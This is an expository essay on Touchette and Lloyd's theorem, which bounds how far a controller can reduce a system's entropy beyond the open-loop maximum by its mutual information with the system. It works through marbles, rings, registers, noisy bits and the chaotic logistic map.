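# Open-loop and closed-loop entropy reduction, and whether the difference marks control

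## Entropy, mutual information and two kinds of controller

Control theory studies how one system, the controller, steers another, as when a thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees or an autopilot keeps an aircraft on its heading. Much of what a controller achieves is a reduction in uncertainty. A house in winter may be at any of a wide range of temperatures with the heating off, but a thermostat keeps it within a degree or so of the setting. Entropy is information theory's standard measure of uncertainty. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd (2000) treat the ability to limit a system's entropy as a prerequisite to control.

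If control were defined as lowering entropy, a bowl would count as a controller, though hardly anyone would call it one. A marble dropped into a bowl from any starting point rolls about, loses its energy to friction and comes to rest at the bottom. This removes the uncertainty about the marble's position as completely as any thermostat could remove uncertainty about a room's temperature. The same definition would also cover water running down a drain and a liquid freezing into a crystal.

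The obvious repair is to count as control only the entropy reduction beyond what was possible without sensing the marble's position. Touchette and Lloyd's main theorem makes this attractive because it relates that extra reduction to how much information the controller has about the system.

### Entropy and information in bits

Shannon entropy, after the mathematician Claude Shannon, is a number computed from the probabilities of a system's possible states:

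H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum is over all states x, and the logarithm is base 2, so entropy is measured in bits. If we divide the bowl into eight cells and the marble is equally likely to start in any of them, H(X) is 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the marble. Once the marble is certain to be in one cell, the entropy is 0. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which states have them. A thermostat stuck at 40 degrees therefore gives a room the same low entropy as one that holds it at 20. This is one good reason to agree with Touchette and Lloyd that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy.

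Conditional entropy, H(X|C), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning the value of another variable C. It is the entropy of X given each value c, averaged over the values of C according to their probabilities. If we learn only which half of the bowl holds the marble, four equally likely cells remain, so H(X|C) is 2 bits.

Mutual information is the difference between the two:

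I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C)

In the example, the mutual information is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Errors reduce it, to about 0.53 bits if the report of which half holds the marble is wrong one time in ten. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and C are independent, so a positive value shows that they are correlated. It doesn't show how the correlation arose, since the measure is symmetric and C has as much information about X as X has about C.

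Learning where the marble is does not move it. An observer who peeks under a cloth has reduced her own uncertainty, H(X|C), while for everyone else the marble still has 3 bits of entropy. Touchette and Lloyd insist on this distinction. Control, in their sense, has to lower the entropy of the state for all observers, including those who know nothing about the controller, and that requires a physical action on the system. The quantity of interest is therefore the entropy reduction

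ΔH = H(X) − H(X')

where X is the state before the action and X' the state after it. For the marble, ΔH = 3 − 0 = 3 bits.

### The same actions, with and without sensing

Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), a longer treatment of the same ideas, models control as a single step with three random variables. X is the system's initial state, X' is its final state, and C is the state of the controller, which selects the action. Real controllers usually have a sensor that measures the system and an actuator that acts on it; the model merges the two into C.

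The actuation channel describes the physics of the system. It is the set of transition probabilities p(x'|x,c), each giving the probability that action c takes the system from state x to state x'. The term comes from communication engineering, where a channel is a table of probabilities linking the signal sent to the signal received. Here the input is the state before the action and the output is the state after it, and each action has its own channel. An action may shuffle the states without merging any, which leaves entropy unchanged. It may also send several states to one, as the bowl does, or scatter a single state over many.

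The two kinds of controller have different causal graphs. In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly. The joint probability of all the variables is the product of each variable's probability conditional on the variables whose arrows point to it.

In open-loop control, also known as blind control, the arrows are X → X' and C → X'. Nothing connects X to C:

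p(x, c, x') = p(x) p(c) p(x'|x,c)

In closed-loop control, or sighted control, there is one more arrow, X → C:

p(x, c, x') = p(x) p(c|x) p(x'|x,c)

The two controllers differ only in the middle factor. A blind controller picks its action with the same probabilities p(c) in every state, so I(X;C) = 0, while a sighted controller uses probabilities p(c|x) that vary with the state, so I(X;C) > 0. The actuation channel is the same for both, so comparing them holds the available actions fixed and varies only whether the choice among them can depend on the state.

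"Blind" means only that the controller's action does not depend on the current state of the system. A blind controller may choose at random, and its designer may know a great deal about the system in general. For example, a heating timer may be set for six every morning because mornings are usually cold, but it is blind because it also comes on at six on warm mornings. Touchette and Lloyd give the examples of a throttle and a hand brake, which do the same thing whatever the state of the vehicle.

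Earplugs and noise-cancelling headphones illustrate the contrast. Let X be the sound that arrives at the ear from outside and X' the sound that reaches the eardrum. A foam plug weakens all incoming sound without changing in response to it, and it still reduces entropy. If the ear can distinguish pressure levels a fixed step apart, and all levels within the range are about equally likely, a plug that halves the range halves the number of levels, which removes one bit. (Continuous quantities need a grid like this because, without one, the entropy of an exactly known value is minus infinity. Touchette and Lloyd also divide continuous states into cells where they need well-behaved numbers.) Noise-cancelling headphones have padding that works like the plug, but they also have a microphone and a small loudspeaker. The microphone picks up the incoming wave, a circuit inverts it, and the loudspeaker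 plays the inverted wave to cancel the original. The loudspeaker's output, C, has high mutual information with X. Switching the cancellation off leaves only the padding, so a listener can hear roughly how much the sensing contributes.

### What the theorem limits

The theorem puts a ceiling on that contribution:

ΔH ≤ ΔH_open^max + I(X;C)

ΔH_open^max, the open-loop maximum, is the largest entropy reduction that any fixed action achieves from any starting distribution. The extra reduction beyond this maximum, ΔH − ΔH_open^max, can be no larger than the information, in bits, that the controller has about the initial state. Lloyd first derived this result in a 1989 paper, *Use of mutual information to decrease entropy*, by an argument from physics. Touchette and Lloyd made it the main result of their 2000 letter in *Physical Review Letters*, where they likened a feedback controller to Maxwell's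 demon, the imaginary creature that lowers the entropy of a gas by observing its molecules. In 2004 they gave a short new proof that needs little more than the definitions above.

As an example, a cart sits on a ring of eight stations numbered 0 to 7, and action c moves it c stations clockwise. The cart is equally likely to start at any station, so H(X) = 3 bits. Any fixed move only relabels the stations, so it cannot reduce entropy from any starting distribution, and the maximum open-loop reduction is 0. If a sensor reports which half of the ring the cart is on, the controller can move the cart four stations when it is at 4 to 7 and leave it alone otherwise. The cart then always ends at one of the stations 0 to 3, and the entropy falls from 3 bits to 2. The controller has used 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy. With a sensor that reports the exact station, the controller can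 bring the cart to station 0 every time, using 3 bits of information to remove 3 bits of entropy.

The bowl, by contrast, removes 3 bits of entropy with no sensing. Its open-loop maximum is also 3 bits, because leaving the marble alone is a fixed action that achieves the same reduction, so its extra reduction is zero. Treating extra reduction as the mark of control is appealing because it excludes cases like the bowl.

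### Three claims in one proposal

That proposal bundles together three claims, and the theorem supports them very unequally.

One of them is the inference that a controller which achieves extra reduction had information about the state. This follows directly from the theorem. Touchette and Lloyd state it in the introduction to the 2004 paper, where the extra reduction is a lower bound on the information that the controller must gather. The same inference is the main interest of *Proof Explained*, a post on the forum LessWrong by Alfred Harwood and Alex Altair and the sequel to an introductory post on the theorem. They approach it from agent foundations, a field that studies, among other things, whether a system's achievements can show that it contains some model of its surroundings. They treat the bound as a "selection theorem". If a policy reduces entropy by some number of bits more than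 every blind policy, its actions must share at least that many bits of information with the environment.

The inference is sound within the model, though "had information" means only that C and X correlate. Suppose a dispatcher's timetable fixes both the cart's starting station and the controller's move. The controller then has up to 3 bits of information about the cart without any sensor. The reverse inference fails. Suppose the controller on the ring reads the station number and moves the cart by twice that number. A cart at station 1 goes to 3, a cart at 2 goes to 6, a cart at 3 goes round to 1, and so on. The eight stations map to eight different stations, so the entropy stays at 3 bits. The move takes four equally likely values (0, 2, 4 and 6), each of which narrows the cart down to two stations, so I(X;C) is 2 bits, but none of that information reduces the entropy. Harwood and Altair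 note in their list of open questions that a policy also needs actions that suit the dynamics, which mutual information with the state does not guarantee.

A different claim, meant to exclude marbles and crystals, is that a process with no controller never shows extra reduction. None of the works above asserts this as a general thesis, though Harwood and Altair come close. They consider an environment that sends every state to the same output whatever the action, and they attribute the fall in entropy to the environment's dynamics, not to the policy. For processes that settle or organize by themselves, the claim is trivially true if nothing plays the part of C, because the only "action" is then the process as it runs, and the open-loop maximum is by definition at least as large as the reduction the process achieves. But this excludes such processes only if someone decides beforehand that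 nothing in them counts as C. Mathematically, any variable can be C, including some part of the self-organizing process itself, and with a different choice the extra reduction may be positive.

The most ambitious claim is that either the extra reduction or I(X;C) measures how much control there is. Offering both as measures is a problem because they can differ. For the controller that moves the cart by twice its station number, I(X;C) is 2 and the extra reduction is 0. I(X;C) is an upper bound on the extra reduction, and a controller may fall well below it.

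Touchette and Lloyd do not make this claim either. The nearest thing in the 2004 paper is an efficiency,

η = [H(X')_open − H(X')_closed] / I(X;C)

which divides the entropy that sensing removes, compared with open-loop control, by the information that the sensing supplied. A controller with η = 1 gets a full bit of reduction from each bit it collects. Both of the successful controllers on the ring score 1, although one removes three times as much entropy as the other, and the one that wastes its information scores 0. So η grades how well a controller uses what it has. It does not rank controllers by how much they control.

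More entropy reduction also does not always go with more control in the ordinary sense. Headphones that cancel engine noise but let voices through leave more entropy at the eardrum than headphones that cancel everything, yet picking out the voices is harder. The hand brake is an even more awkward case, because Touchette and Lloyd class it as open-loop control, but its extra reduction is zero by construction. Anyone who takes extra reduction as the measure of control in general must either hold that a driver who pulls the hand brake exerts no control through it, or restrict the claim to closed-loop control, which includes sensing by definition.

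## Entropy reduction without sensing

A system shows extra reduction only if it removes more entropy than the open-loop maximum, which is the most a controller can remove without sensing the system's state. Such a controller can reduce entropy only if the physics of its action brings different states together.

### What an action does to entropy

Once a controller has chosen an action c, the actuation channel reduces to a table p(x'|x,c) of the probabilities that each state x moves to each state x'. Touchette and Lloyd sort these tables into three classes. A dial with four positions, numbered 0 to 3, is enough to illustrate them.

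A one-to-one action never sends two positions to the same position. One example is advancing the dial by one, with 3 going round to 0. Like the cart's moves around the ring, this only relabels the positions, so the entropy stays the same whatever the starting distribution. If the dial is at 0 with probability 1/2, at 1 with probability 1/4, and at 2 and 3 with probability 1/8 each, its entropy is 1.75 bits both before and after the move.

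A many-to-one action merges positions. Suppose a spring pulls the dial from 1 to 0 and from 3 to 2, and leaves it alone at 0 and 2. If all four positions were equally likely, two remain, and the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1. The missing bit is the dial's history: someone who finds it at 0 cannot tell whether it started at 0 or at 1. Touchette and Lloyd call this kind of dynamics dissipative. (Merging states physically also has a cost in heat, which comes up later.)

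A one-to-many action scatters a single position over several. A worn mechanism might leave the dial where it is half the time and advance it by one the other half. If the starting position is known, the entropy rises from 0 bits to 1. Touchette and Lloyd trace such scattering to inaccurate actuators and outside disturbances. They also point out that we can always describe it as a random draw between deterministic tables, with the result hidden from the controller. The worn mechanism is a hidden coin toss between "stay" and "advance by one", neither of which would raise the entropy on its own.

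Real actions often merge and scatter at once. For any fixed action, the two effects combine in a simple formula, which follows from writing the joint entropy of X and X' in two ways:

H(X) − H(X') = H(X|X') − H(X'|X)

The first term on the right measures merging, as the uncertainty about where the system started, given where it ended up. The second measures scattering, as the uncertainty about where the system will end up, given where it started. An action reduces entropy when it merges states more than it scatters them.

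| Action on the dial | Class | Entropy if all four positions are equally likely | Entropy if the dial starts at 0 for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance by one | one-to-one | 2 → 2 bits | 0 → 0 bits |
| Pull 1 to 0 and 3 to 2 | many-to-one | 2 → 1 bits | 0 → 0 bits |
| Stay or advance by one, on a coin toss | one-to-many | 2 → 2 bits | 0 → 1 bits |
| Go to 0 or 1, on a coin toss, from any position | merges and scatters | 2 → 1 bits | 0 → 1 bits |

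The last row shows that whether an action reduces entropy depends on where the system starts, since the same action removes a bit in one column and adds a bit in the other. Even the spring, which only merges states, removes no entropy if the dial starts at 0 or 2, because there are then no states to merge. In his master's thesis, *Information-Theoretic Aspects in the Control of Dynamical Systems*, Touchette (2000) similarly notes that most of the physical systems in a longer list belong to their entropy class only on average or for typical states.

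Merging states lets a controller reduce entropy without information, and Touchette says that dissipative processes underlie most open-loop controllers. His example is a railway junction where trains arrive on either of two tracks and must leave on a single one. If the junction has a switch that connects only one incoming track at a time, a signalman has to know which track the train is on, which is one bit of information when both are equally likely. A wrong setting causes a crash. Engineers could instead merge the two tracks permanently, so that every train reaches the outgoing track without a signalman. Both designs remove the uncertainty about the train's track, but only the switch requires information about each train.

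### Why choosing at random doesn't help

For a given starting distribution, the entropy reduction that a fixed action c achieves is

ΔH_c = H(X) − H(X'|c)

where H(X'|c) is the entropy of the final state when the controller always takes action c. To compute it, we run the starting distribution through the table for c, p(x'|c) = Σ p(x'|x,c) p(x), with the sum over all x, and take the entropy of the result.

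In this notation, the open-loop maximum is the largest ΔH_c over all actions and all starting distributions, not just the actual one. This definition includes only fixed actions, although a blind controller may also choose its action at random. It can leave out random choices because, for any starting distribution, no random mixture of actions reduces entropy by more than the best single action does. Touchette and Lloyd announced this theorem in their 2000 letter and proved it in the 2004 paper.

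The proof takes one line. Suppose a blind controller takes each action c with probability p(c). Then

H(X') ≥ H(X'|C) = Σ p(c) H(X'|c) ≥ min H(X'|c)

where the minimum is over the available actions. The first inequality holds because learning which action the controller took cannot, on average, make an observer less certain of the final state. The equality is the definition of conditional entropy. The last inequality holds because an average is never lower than the smallest number that goes into it. Subtracting everything from H(X) turns the inequalities around, so the controller's reduction H(X) − H(X') is at most the largest ΔH_c. A controller that always takes the best action reaches that limit.

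The argument holds only if the controller is blind, meaning that its action is independent of the state. Each action is then applied to the full starting distribution, so H(X'|c) is the entropy that would remain if the controller always took action c. A sighted controller can use an action only in the states that suit it, so the entropies in its average may not be achievable by any fixed action from the full distribution.

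Randomizing can do harm at either inequality. At the second, the controller sometimes takes inferior actions. At the first, harm can occur even when all the actions are equally good. Suppose one action sends the dial to 0 from anywhere and another sends it to 1 from anywhere. Either action, taken every time, removes all 2 bits of entropy. A controller that tosses a coin between them leaves 1 bit, because an observer who didn't see the toss can't tell whether the dial is at 0 or 1. The gap between H(X') and H(X'|C) is the mutual information I(X';C), which is 1 bit here because the controller has copied the randomness of its choice into the system.

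In Touchette and Lloyd's example, the system is a single bit that the controller can either leave alone or flip. If the bit is 0 nine times out of ten, its entropy is about 0.47 bits. Always leaving it alone, or always flipping it, keeps the entropy the same. Choosing between the two by coin toss raises the entropy to 1 bit, the maximum for a single bit, unless it was already there.

If several actions are equally good and lead to the same final distribution, a controller can choose among them at random and do just as well. A consistent controller can still do badly, since it may always take the worst action available. But the theorem simplifies the search for the open-loop maximum, because we can find it by checking the actions one at a time. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, the introductory post that precedes *Proof Explained*, defines the maximum over all blind policies,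 including random ones, and the result is the same number as Touchette and Lloyd's.

### Two registers with the same maximum

The theorem guarantees that some fixed action is best, but it doesn't specify who or what finds it. Two examples from *Proof Explained* show why this matters. In both, the system is a string of five binary digits, such as the contents of a small memory register. All 32 strings are equally likely at the start, so H(X) is 5 bits.

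One register clears itself. The string becomes 00000 whatever the controller does, so every action removes 5 bits of entropy. The other register has a clear button. Pressing it sets the string to 00000 and removes 5 bits, while every other action leaves the string unchanged and removes none.

The maximum open-loop entropy reduction is 5 bits for both registers. Each register's 32 states can hold at most 5 bits of entropy, and the final entropy can't fall below zero. Therefore no controller, open-loop or closed-loop, can reduce the entropy of either register by more than 5 bits.

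However, the self-clearing register loses its entropy even if the controller is switched off or broken, while the register with the button loses it only if something selects the right action. Suppose the controller has 32 actions, one of which is the button, and picks among them at random. The string 00000 then comes up about 6% of the time and each of the others about 3%, which leaves roughly 4.98 of the original 5 bits of entropy. If a million useless actions were added, the controller would remove almost no entropy, but the maximum open-loop reduction would still be 5 bits because it depends only on the best action, however hard that action is to find.

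So blind reduction does take some information. Barring luck, whoever clears the register has to know which button clears it. This is knowledge of the actuation channel, p(x'|x,c), rather than of the string in the register, so I(X;C) is zero however much of it the controller or its designer has. Touchette also allows open-loop strategies to use general features of the system, such as its geometry, much as the heating timer relies on mornings usually being cold.

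### A baseline with no action

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* in places describes the open-loop maximum as the reduction that "the environment can do on its own". This description fits the self-clearing register but not the register with the button, which does nothing on its own. *Proof Explained* nevertheless treats the button example as a case where the maximum captures entropy-reducing qualities of the environment itself rather than of a policy.

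The formal definition is correct, but the phrase "on its own" is an inexact gloss on it. The phrase describes what the environment does unaided, while the maximum measures what the environment makes possible for a controller that can't see the state. The 5 bits do belong to the environment in the sense that the maximum depends only on the actuation channel, not on any particular controller. A controller can press a clear button only if the register has one. But the controller still has to act, as in the introductory post's own analogy for a blind policy, wearing earplugs. The quiet they produce counts towards the maximum under the post's formal definition, even though the room doesn't put them in.

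To keep the two apart, we need a separate no-action baseline. Let X'_0 be the final state when the controller is absent or idle, and define the unaided reduction as

ΔH_0 = H(X) − H(X'_0)

from the same starting distribution as the reduction we want to compare it with. The reduction by the best fixed action then splits into two parts:

max ΔH_c = ΔH_0 + (max ΔH_c − ΔH_0)

The part in brackets is the gain from choosing a good blind action over doing nothing, and it is the second number in each sum below, in bits. With all 32 strings equally likely, the reduction is 5 + 0 for the self-clearing register and 0 + 5 for the register with the button. For the marble in the bowl, it is 3 + 0. For an earplug that removes one bit from the sound at the eardrum, it is 0 + 1, if we ignore the room's effect on the sound.

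Touchette comes close to this distinction when he writes that actuators work by augmenting a system's "natural, non-controlled" dynamics, but neither he nor Lloyd gives the unaided reduction its own term in the bound. One reason to hesitate before adding one is that ΔH_0 depends on which action counts as "do nothing", and the actuation channel lists the available actions without identifying that one. The idle action is obvious for a button. It is less obvious for a throttle, because letting go might close the throttle or leave it where the driver last set it, and the two can give different baselines.

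Some controllers have no idle setting, so the unaided reduction can exceed the open-loop maximum. Suppose our four-position dial always settles at 0 if nobody touches it, but the controller can only spin it to a random position. From a uniform start, the dial's entropy falls by 2 bits if it is left alone. With the controller attached, its final entropy is always 2 bits, so the open-loop maximum is 0. Using the open-loop maximum as an estimate of the unaided reduction can therefore give a figure that is too high or too low.

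The two quantities also differ when entropy is rising. In their 2000 letter, Touchette and Lloyd consider the logistic map, a standard example of chaos in which a number x between 0 and 1 becomes r·x·(1 − x) at each step. The controller can make small adjustments to r, but only to settings at which the map is chaotic. At these settings, a small interval of possible values stretches on average by a factor of 2^λ per step, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive and depends on r. Uncertainty about x therefore grows by about λ bits per step, and no blind choice of r can reverse this. A blind controller can only slow the growth by picking the setting with the smallest exponent, λ_min, so the open-loop maximum is −λ_min, a negative number. If r normally sits at a setting with a larger exponent, the uncontrolled system's entropy rises faster than this, so the open-loop maximum already includes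 the benefit of the best blind adjustment.

The proposal to identify control with extra reduction gives no credit to the person who finds and presses the clear button if the baseline is the open-loop maximum, just as it gives none to the marble or the hand brake. Subtracting only the unaided reduction would be enough to exclude processes that lose entropy by themselves, and the button-presser would still be credited with 5 bits. But she achieves that reduction with I(X;C) = 0. Measured from the no-action baseline, reduction can exceed the controller's information about the state by any amount, so the proposal loses the link between reduction and information that made it attractive.

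## How much sensing can add

The information a controller gets from sensing limits how far it can reduce entropy beyond the open-loop maximum. Sensing lets the controller apply each action to a narrower range of states, but it doesn't change what the action does to those states. The open-loop maximum already limits how much an action can reduce entropy over any range of states.

### Proving the bound

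When the cart on the ring has the sensor that reports only which half it is on, someone who sees the controller choose to move it four stations can work out that it started at 4, 5, 6 or 7, with equal probability. Given that knowledge, the sensor no longer matters, because the move has exactly the effect it would have if a blind controller made it every time and the cart always started at one of those four stations.

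Touchette and Lloyd built their 2004 proof on this observation. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of starting states on the occasions when the controller takes action c:

p(x|c) = p(c|x) p(x) / p(c)

On those occasions, the final state has the distribution

p(x'|c) = Σ p(x'|x,c) p(x|c)

with the sum over all x. This is the formula for a fixed action, except that p(x|c) has replaced p(x). So a sighted controller that has chosen c is equivalent to a blind controller that always chooses c and faces the starting distribution p(x|c). The open-loop maximum covers every starting distribution, including this one, so

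H(X|c) − H(X'|c) ≤ ΔH_open^max

The same limit holds for every action the controller uses, and therefore for their average, weighted by how often it uses each one:

H(X|C) − H(X'|C) ≤ ΔH_open^max

This is still a statement about an observer who knows which action the controller took. Someone who doesn't know can't be less uncertain on average, so H(X') ≥ H(X'|C), and

H(X') ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open^max

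Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem:

ΔH ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_open^max = I(X;C) + ΔH_open^max

The proof assumes nothing about the controller's goal, the quality of its sensor or the form of the dynamics. But it requires the maximum to be taken over all starting distributions, because p(x|c) usually differs from p(x), and the choice of baseline depends on this step. The proof also covers only one round of sensing and acting, as Cao and Feito (2012) make explicit when they restate the bound in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*.

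Touchette translates the result into numbers of states. A system with entropy H is spread over roughly 2^H states, so each bit of information lets the controller halve, at best, the number of states left at the end. The controller can't get around this limit by processing its sensor readings, because anything it computes from a reading contains at most as much information about the system as the reading itself (the data processing inequality).

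### Following the entropy through one round

The proof discards two quantities along the way. If we keep them, we get an exact identity instead of an inequality. By the definition of mutual information, H(X) = H(X|C) + I(X;C) and H(X') = H(X'|C) + I(X';C). Subtracting one from the other gives

ΔH = [H(X|C) − H(X'|C)] + I(X;C) − I(X';C)

Reading the controller's setting lowers an observer's uncertainty about the system from H(X) to H(X|C). The difference, I(X;C), is the information gathered. Cao and Feito treat measurement as a separate stage and find that it lowers the average entropy by I(X;C) before the controller acts on the system.

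The controller then acts, and her uncertainty changes from H(X|C) to H(X'|C). The bracketed difference is the compression due to her actions, which is negative if they scatter states more than they merge them.

Finally, she forgets the controller's setting, C. Her uncertainty about the system's final state, X', rises from H(X'|C) to H(X'), the uncertainty of anyone who never saw the controller. The rise, I(X';C), is the correlation left unused, which is the information the setting still gives about the final state.

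The theorem caps the compression at the open-loop maximum and drops the unused correlation, which can't be negative. A controller therefore falls short of the bound by

[ΔH_open^max − compression] + I(X';C)

Neither term can be negative, so the controller reaches the bound exactly when both are zero. This requires every action it uses to reduce the entropy of its own share of the states by the full open-loop maximum, and the final state to be independent of which action it took. Touchette gave sufficient conditions for a controller to be optimal, meaning that its extra reduction equals its information, and hoped that someone would find a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, which the identity supplies. In 2004, Touchette and Lloyd proved the special case where every action achieves the same reduction in open loop and closed loop. The controller is then optimal if and only if I(X';C)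 = 0.

The identity shows where the information goes when the cart moves by twice its station number. The moves compress nothing, and the final station reveals where the cart started, and hence which move it made, so all 2 bits gathered remain as unused correlation. ("Unused" is a slightly loose name. A blind controller that tosses a coin also ends up correlated with the system, although it had no information to use.)

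In most cases, entropy reduction is partly open-loop and partly closed-loop. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes a game in which a computer picks one of the 32 five-digit binary strings at random, and a player enters a guess. If the guess matches, the computer outputs 00000; otherwise it outputs the string it picked. A player who can see the first few digits copies them and fills in the rest with 1s. The table applies the identity to several players, with all quantities in bits.

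| What the player sees and does | Compression | Information gathered | Correlation left unused | Entropy reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; guesses 11111 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| First digit | 0.06 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| First two digits | 0.06 | 2 | 1.70 | 0.36 |
| First four digits | 0.06 | 4 | 1.89 | 2.17 |
| All five digits; copies them | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| All five digits; inverts each one | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

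A fixed guess merges only two strings, the guess and 00000, so the open-loop maximum is 1 bit. The theorem therefore allows the player who sees four digits a reduction of up to 5 bits, but she achieves only 2.17. Half the time her last digit is wrong and the computer outputs its original string, but anyone who knows her guess already knows four of its five digits. The player who inverts the digits never matches, so the computer always outputs its original string, and anyone who knows his guess can work out the whole string.

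The table also shows that the theorem's limit of at most one extra bit of reduction per bit of information applies only to the total, not to what each further bit can add. Going from no digits to one adds 0.09 bits of reduction, while going from four digits to five adds 2.83. Similarly, the last digit of a combination lock's code is far more useful to someone who already has the others.

### The proof from conservation of entropy

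In their 2000 letter, Touchette and Lloyd derive the theorem differently, by treating the system and everything that affects it as one closed whole. They add imaginary surroundings to the controller, chosen so that the whole evolves one-to-one and its total entropy stays constant. These surroundings start out independent of the system and needn't correspond to anything physical.

If B stands for the controller and surroundings together, conservation means that H(X,B) = H(X',B'). A joint entropy is the sum of the two separate entropies minus their mutual information, so this rearranges to

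ΔH = [H(B') − H(B)] + I(X;B) − I(X';B')

The equation has the same form as the identity above but a more physical meaning. If the system loses entropy, either B gains some or the correlation between the system and B decreases. Since the surroundings have no information about the system, I(X;B) equals I(X;C). For a blind controller, I(X;C) is zero, and the remaining terms add up to at most the open-loop maximum. Adding I(X;C) back gives the bound.

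The last step assumes that an initial correlation can't push the remaining terms above their open-loop maximum. This is true, but the letter gives no argument for it. The 2004 proof justifies it by treating each action separately, and needs no closed system or conservation law. Touchette and Lloyd, however, recommend the later proof because it gives some indication of when a controller reaches the bound.

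### One bit and an unreliable sensor

The simplest case in which all the entropy reduction comes from sensing is a single bit that the controller can either keep or flip. Touchette and Lloyd call it the controlled-NOT controller, after a logic gate that flips one bit when another bit is 1. Keeping and flipping are both one-to-one, so the maximum open-loop entropy reduction is 0.

With a perfect sensor, the controller keeps the bit when it reads 0 and flips it when it reads 1. The bit always ends at 0. The entropy falls by H(X), which is also the information the sensor supplied, so the controller reaches the bound.

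Now suppose the sensor gives the wrong reading with probability e, and the controller trusts it anyway. The bit ends at 0 when the reading is right and at 1 when it is wrong, whatever its initial value. Its final entropy is therefore that of a coin that lands heads with probability e:

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

The reduction is H(X) − h(e), and the controller's information is I(X;C) = H(C) − h(e). In this example, the theorem is therefore equivalent to H(X) ≤ H(C), which means the readings are at least as uncertain as the bit. This is true because random errors push the readings towards an even split between 0 and 1.

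| Probability that the bit starts at 0 | Sensor error e | H(X) | Information I(X;C) | Entropy reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.10 | −0.25 |

The controller reaches the bound when the sensor is always right, when it is always wrong, or when the bit is equally likely to start at 0 or 1. A sensor that is always wrong is as informative as a perfect one, but the bit ends at 1 every time instead of 0.

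In his thesis, Touchette was puzzled by the case where the bit is equally likely to start as 0 or 1. He believed that I(X';C) was not zero there, which would have left the controller's optimality unexplained. Touchette and Lloyd (2004) correctly state that it is zero. The final state is 1 exactly when the sensor makes an error, and with equally likely starting values, the reading gives no information about whether it is wrong.

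In the last row of the table, the controller has information about the bit but still raises its entropy. The bit starts at 0 nine times out of ten and the sensor is wrong one time in five, so a reading of 1 is more likely to be wrong (18% of all cases) than correct (8%). A controller that flips the bit on a reading of 1 therefore changes a 0 to a 1 more often than it changes a 1 to a 0. Always keeping the bit would be better, with a reduction of 0, and no other rule beats that. Flipping on a reading of 1, flipping on a reading of 0, always keeping and always flipping leave the bit at 0 with probability 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, and any random mixture of these rules gives a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The lowest entropy available is therefore the initial 0.47 bits. The sensor supplies 0.10 bits of information, but no rule can use it to reduce the entropy.

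The actuator can also be unreliable. Touchette considers one that does the opposite of what the controller selects with probability d. If the sensor is perfect, the final entropy is h(d), so an actuator error raises the final entropy as much as a sensor error of the same size. But the two losses appear in different terms of the identity. With a faulty sensor, the actions neither compress nor scatter, and any shortfall from the bound is unused correlation. With a faulty actuator and a perfect sensor, the compression is negative. For d = 0.1 and an even start, the controller gathers 1 bit and the actuator scatters 0.47 bits, leaving a reduction of 0.53 bits.

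Touchette reports that when a bit is equally likely to start at 0 or 1 and both kinds of error can occur, the reduction equals [1 − h(d)] · I(X;C), though he found no proof. The formula is an approximation. If each error has probability 0.1, the bit ends at 1 when exactly one of them occurs, which has probability 0.18. The reduction is then 1 − h(0.18), or 0.32 bits, but the formula gives 0.28.

### When every action adds entropy

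Sensing can be necessary even to keep entropy where it is. This happens when the open-loop maximum is negative, as it is for the chaotic logistic map, where every available setting of r stretches the uncertainty about x. With λ_min again as the smallest available Lyapunov exponent, the theorem becomes

ΔH ≤ −λ_min + I(X;C)

The controller needs at least λ_min bits of information at every step to keep the entropy from rising, and more than that to lower it.

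The 2000 letter explains how the controller uses this information. Suppose x could be anywhere in an interval of width ε. A sensor divides the interval into a cells of equal width and reports which one contains x. For each cell, the controller picks the value of r that carries the cell onto a target point. The map stretches each cell by a factor of 2^λ, but all the cells land in the same place, so the new interval has width 2^λ·ε/a. If a = 2^λ, the width stays at ε. In the identity, the actions then contribute −λ, the sensor contributes log₂ a, which equals λ, and no information is left unused.

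Touchette and Lloyd simulated a controller of this kind, using Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's method for controlling chaos. The target is x* = (r − 1)/r. The map leaves x* where it is but magnifies any small deviation from it. When the sensor reading falls within a narrow band around x*, the controller shifts r in proportion to the distance between the reading and x*. Otherwise it leaves r alone until the chaotic motion brings x back into the band. In one run, with r = 3.7825 and a band from 0.725 to 0.745, the controller held x near 0.7355 from step 50 to step 150. The chaos returned as soon as they switched the controller off.

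To measure entropy, they ran about 10,000 trajectories from different starting points and made a histogram of the positions at each step. Once the controller was on, the entropy fell quickly and then levelled off. At that stage ΔH is zero, and the theorem limits how tightly the controller can confine x with a given sensor.

They repeated this for four targets. The table gives the exponent λ* for each in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and the information the controller needs per step in bits. The last two columns compare the average stretching factor that the exponent implies with the actual factor close to the target, r − 2.

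| Target x* | Setting r | Exponent λ* (nats) | Information needed (bits) | Average stretching, e^λ* | Stretching near the target, r − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7218 | 3.5950 | 0.1745 | 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.60 |
| 0.7284 | 3.6825 | 0.3461 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.68 |
| 0.7356 | 3.7825 | 0.4088 | 0.59 | 1.51 | 1.78 |
| 0.7455 | 3.9290 | 0.5488 | 0.79 | 1.73 | 1.93 |

One type of sensor was quantized, meaning that it reported x only to the nearest cell of width ε_m. The positions under control were then spread roughly evenly over an interval of width ε, and the theorem requires

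ε ≥ e^λ* · ε_m

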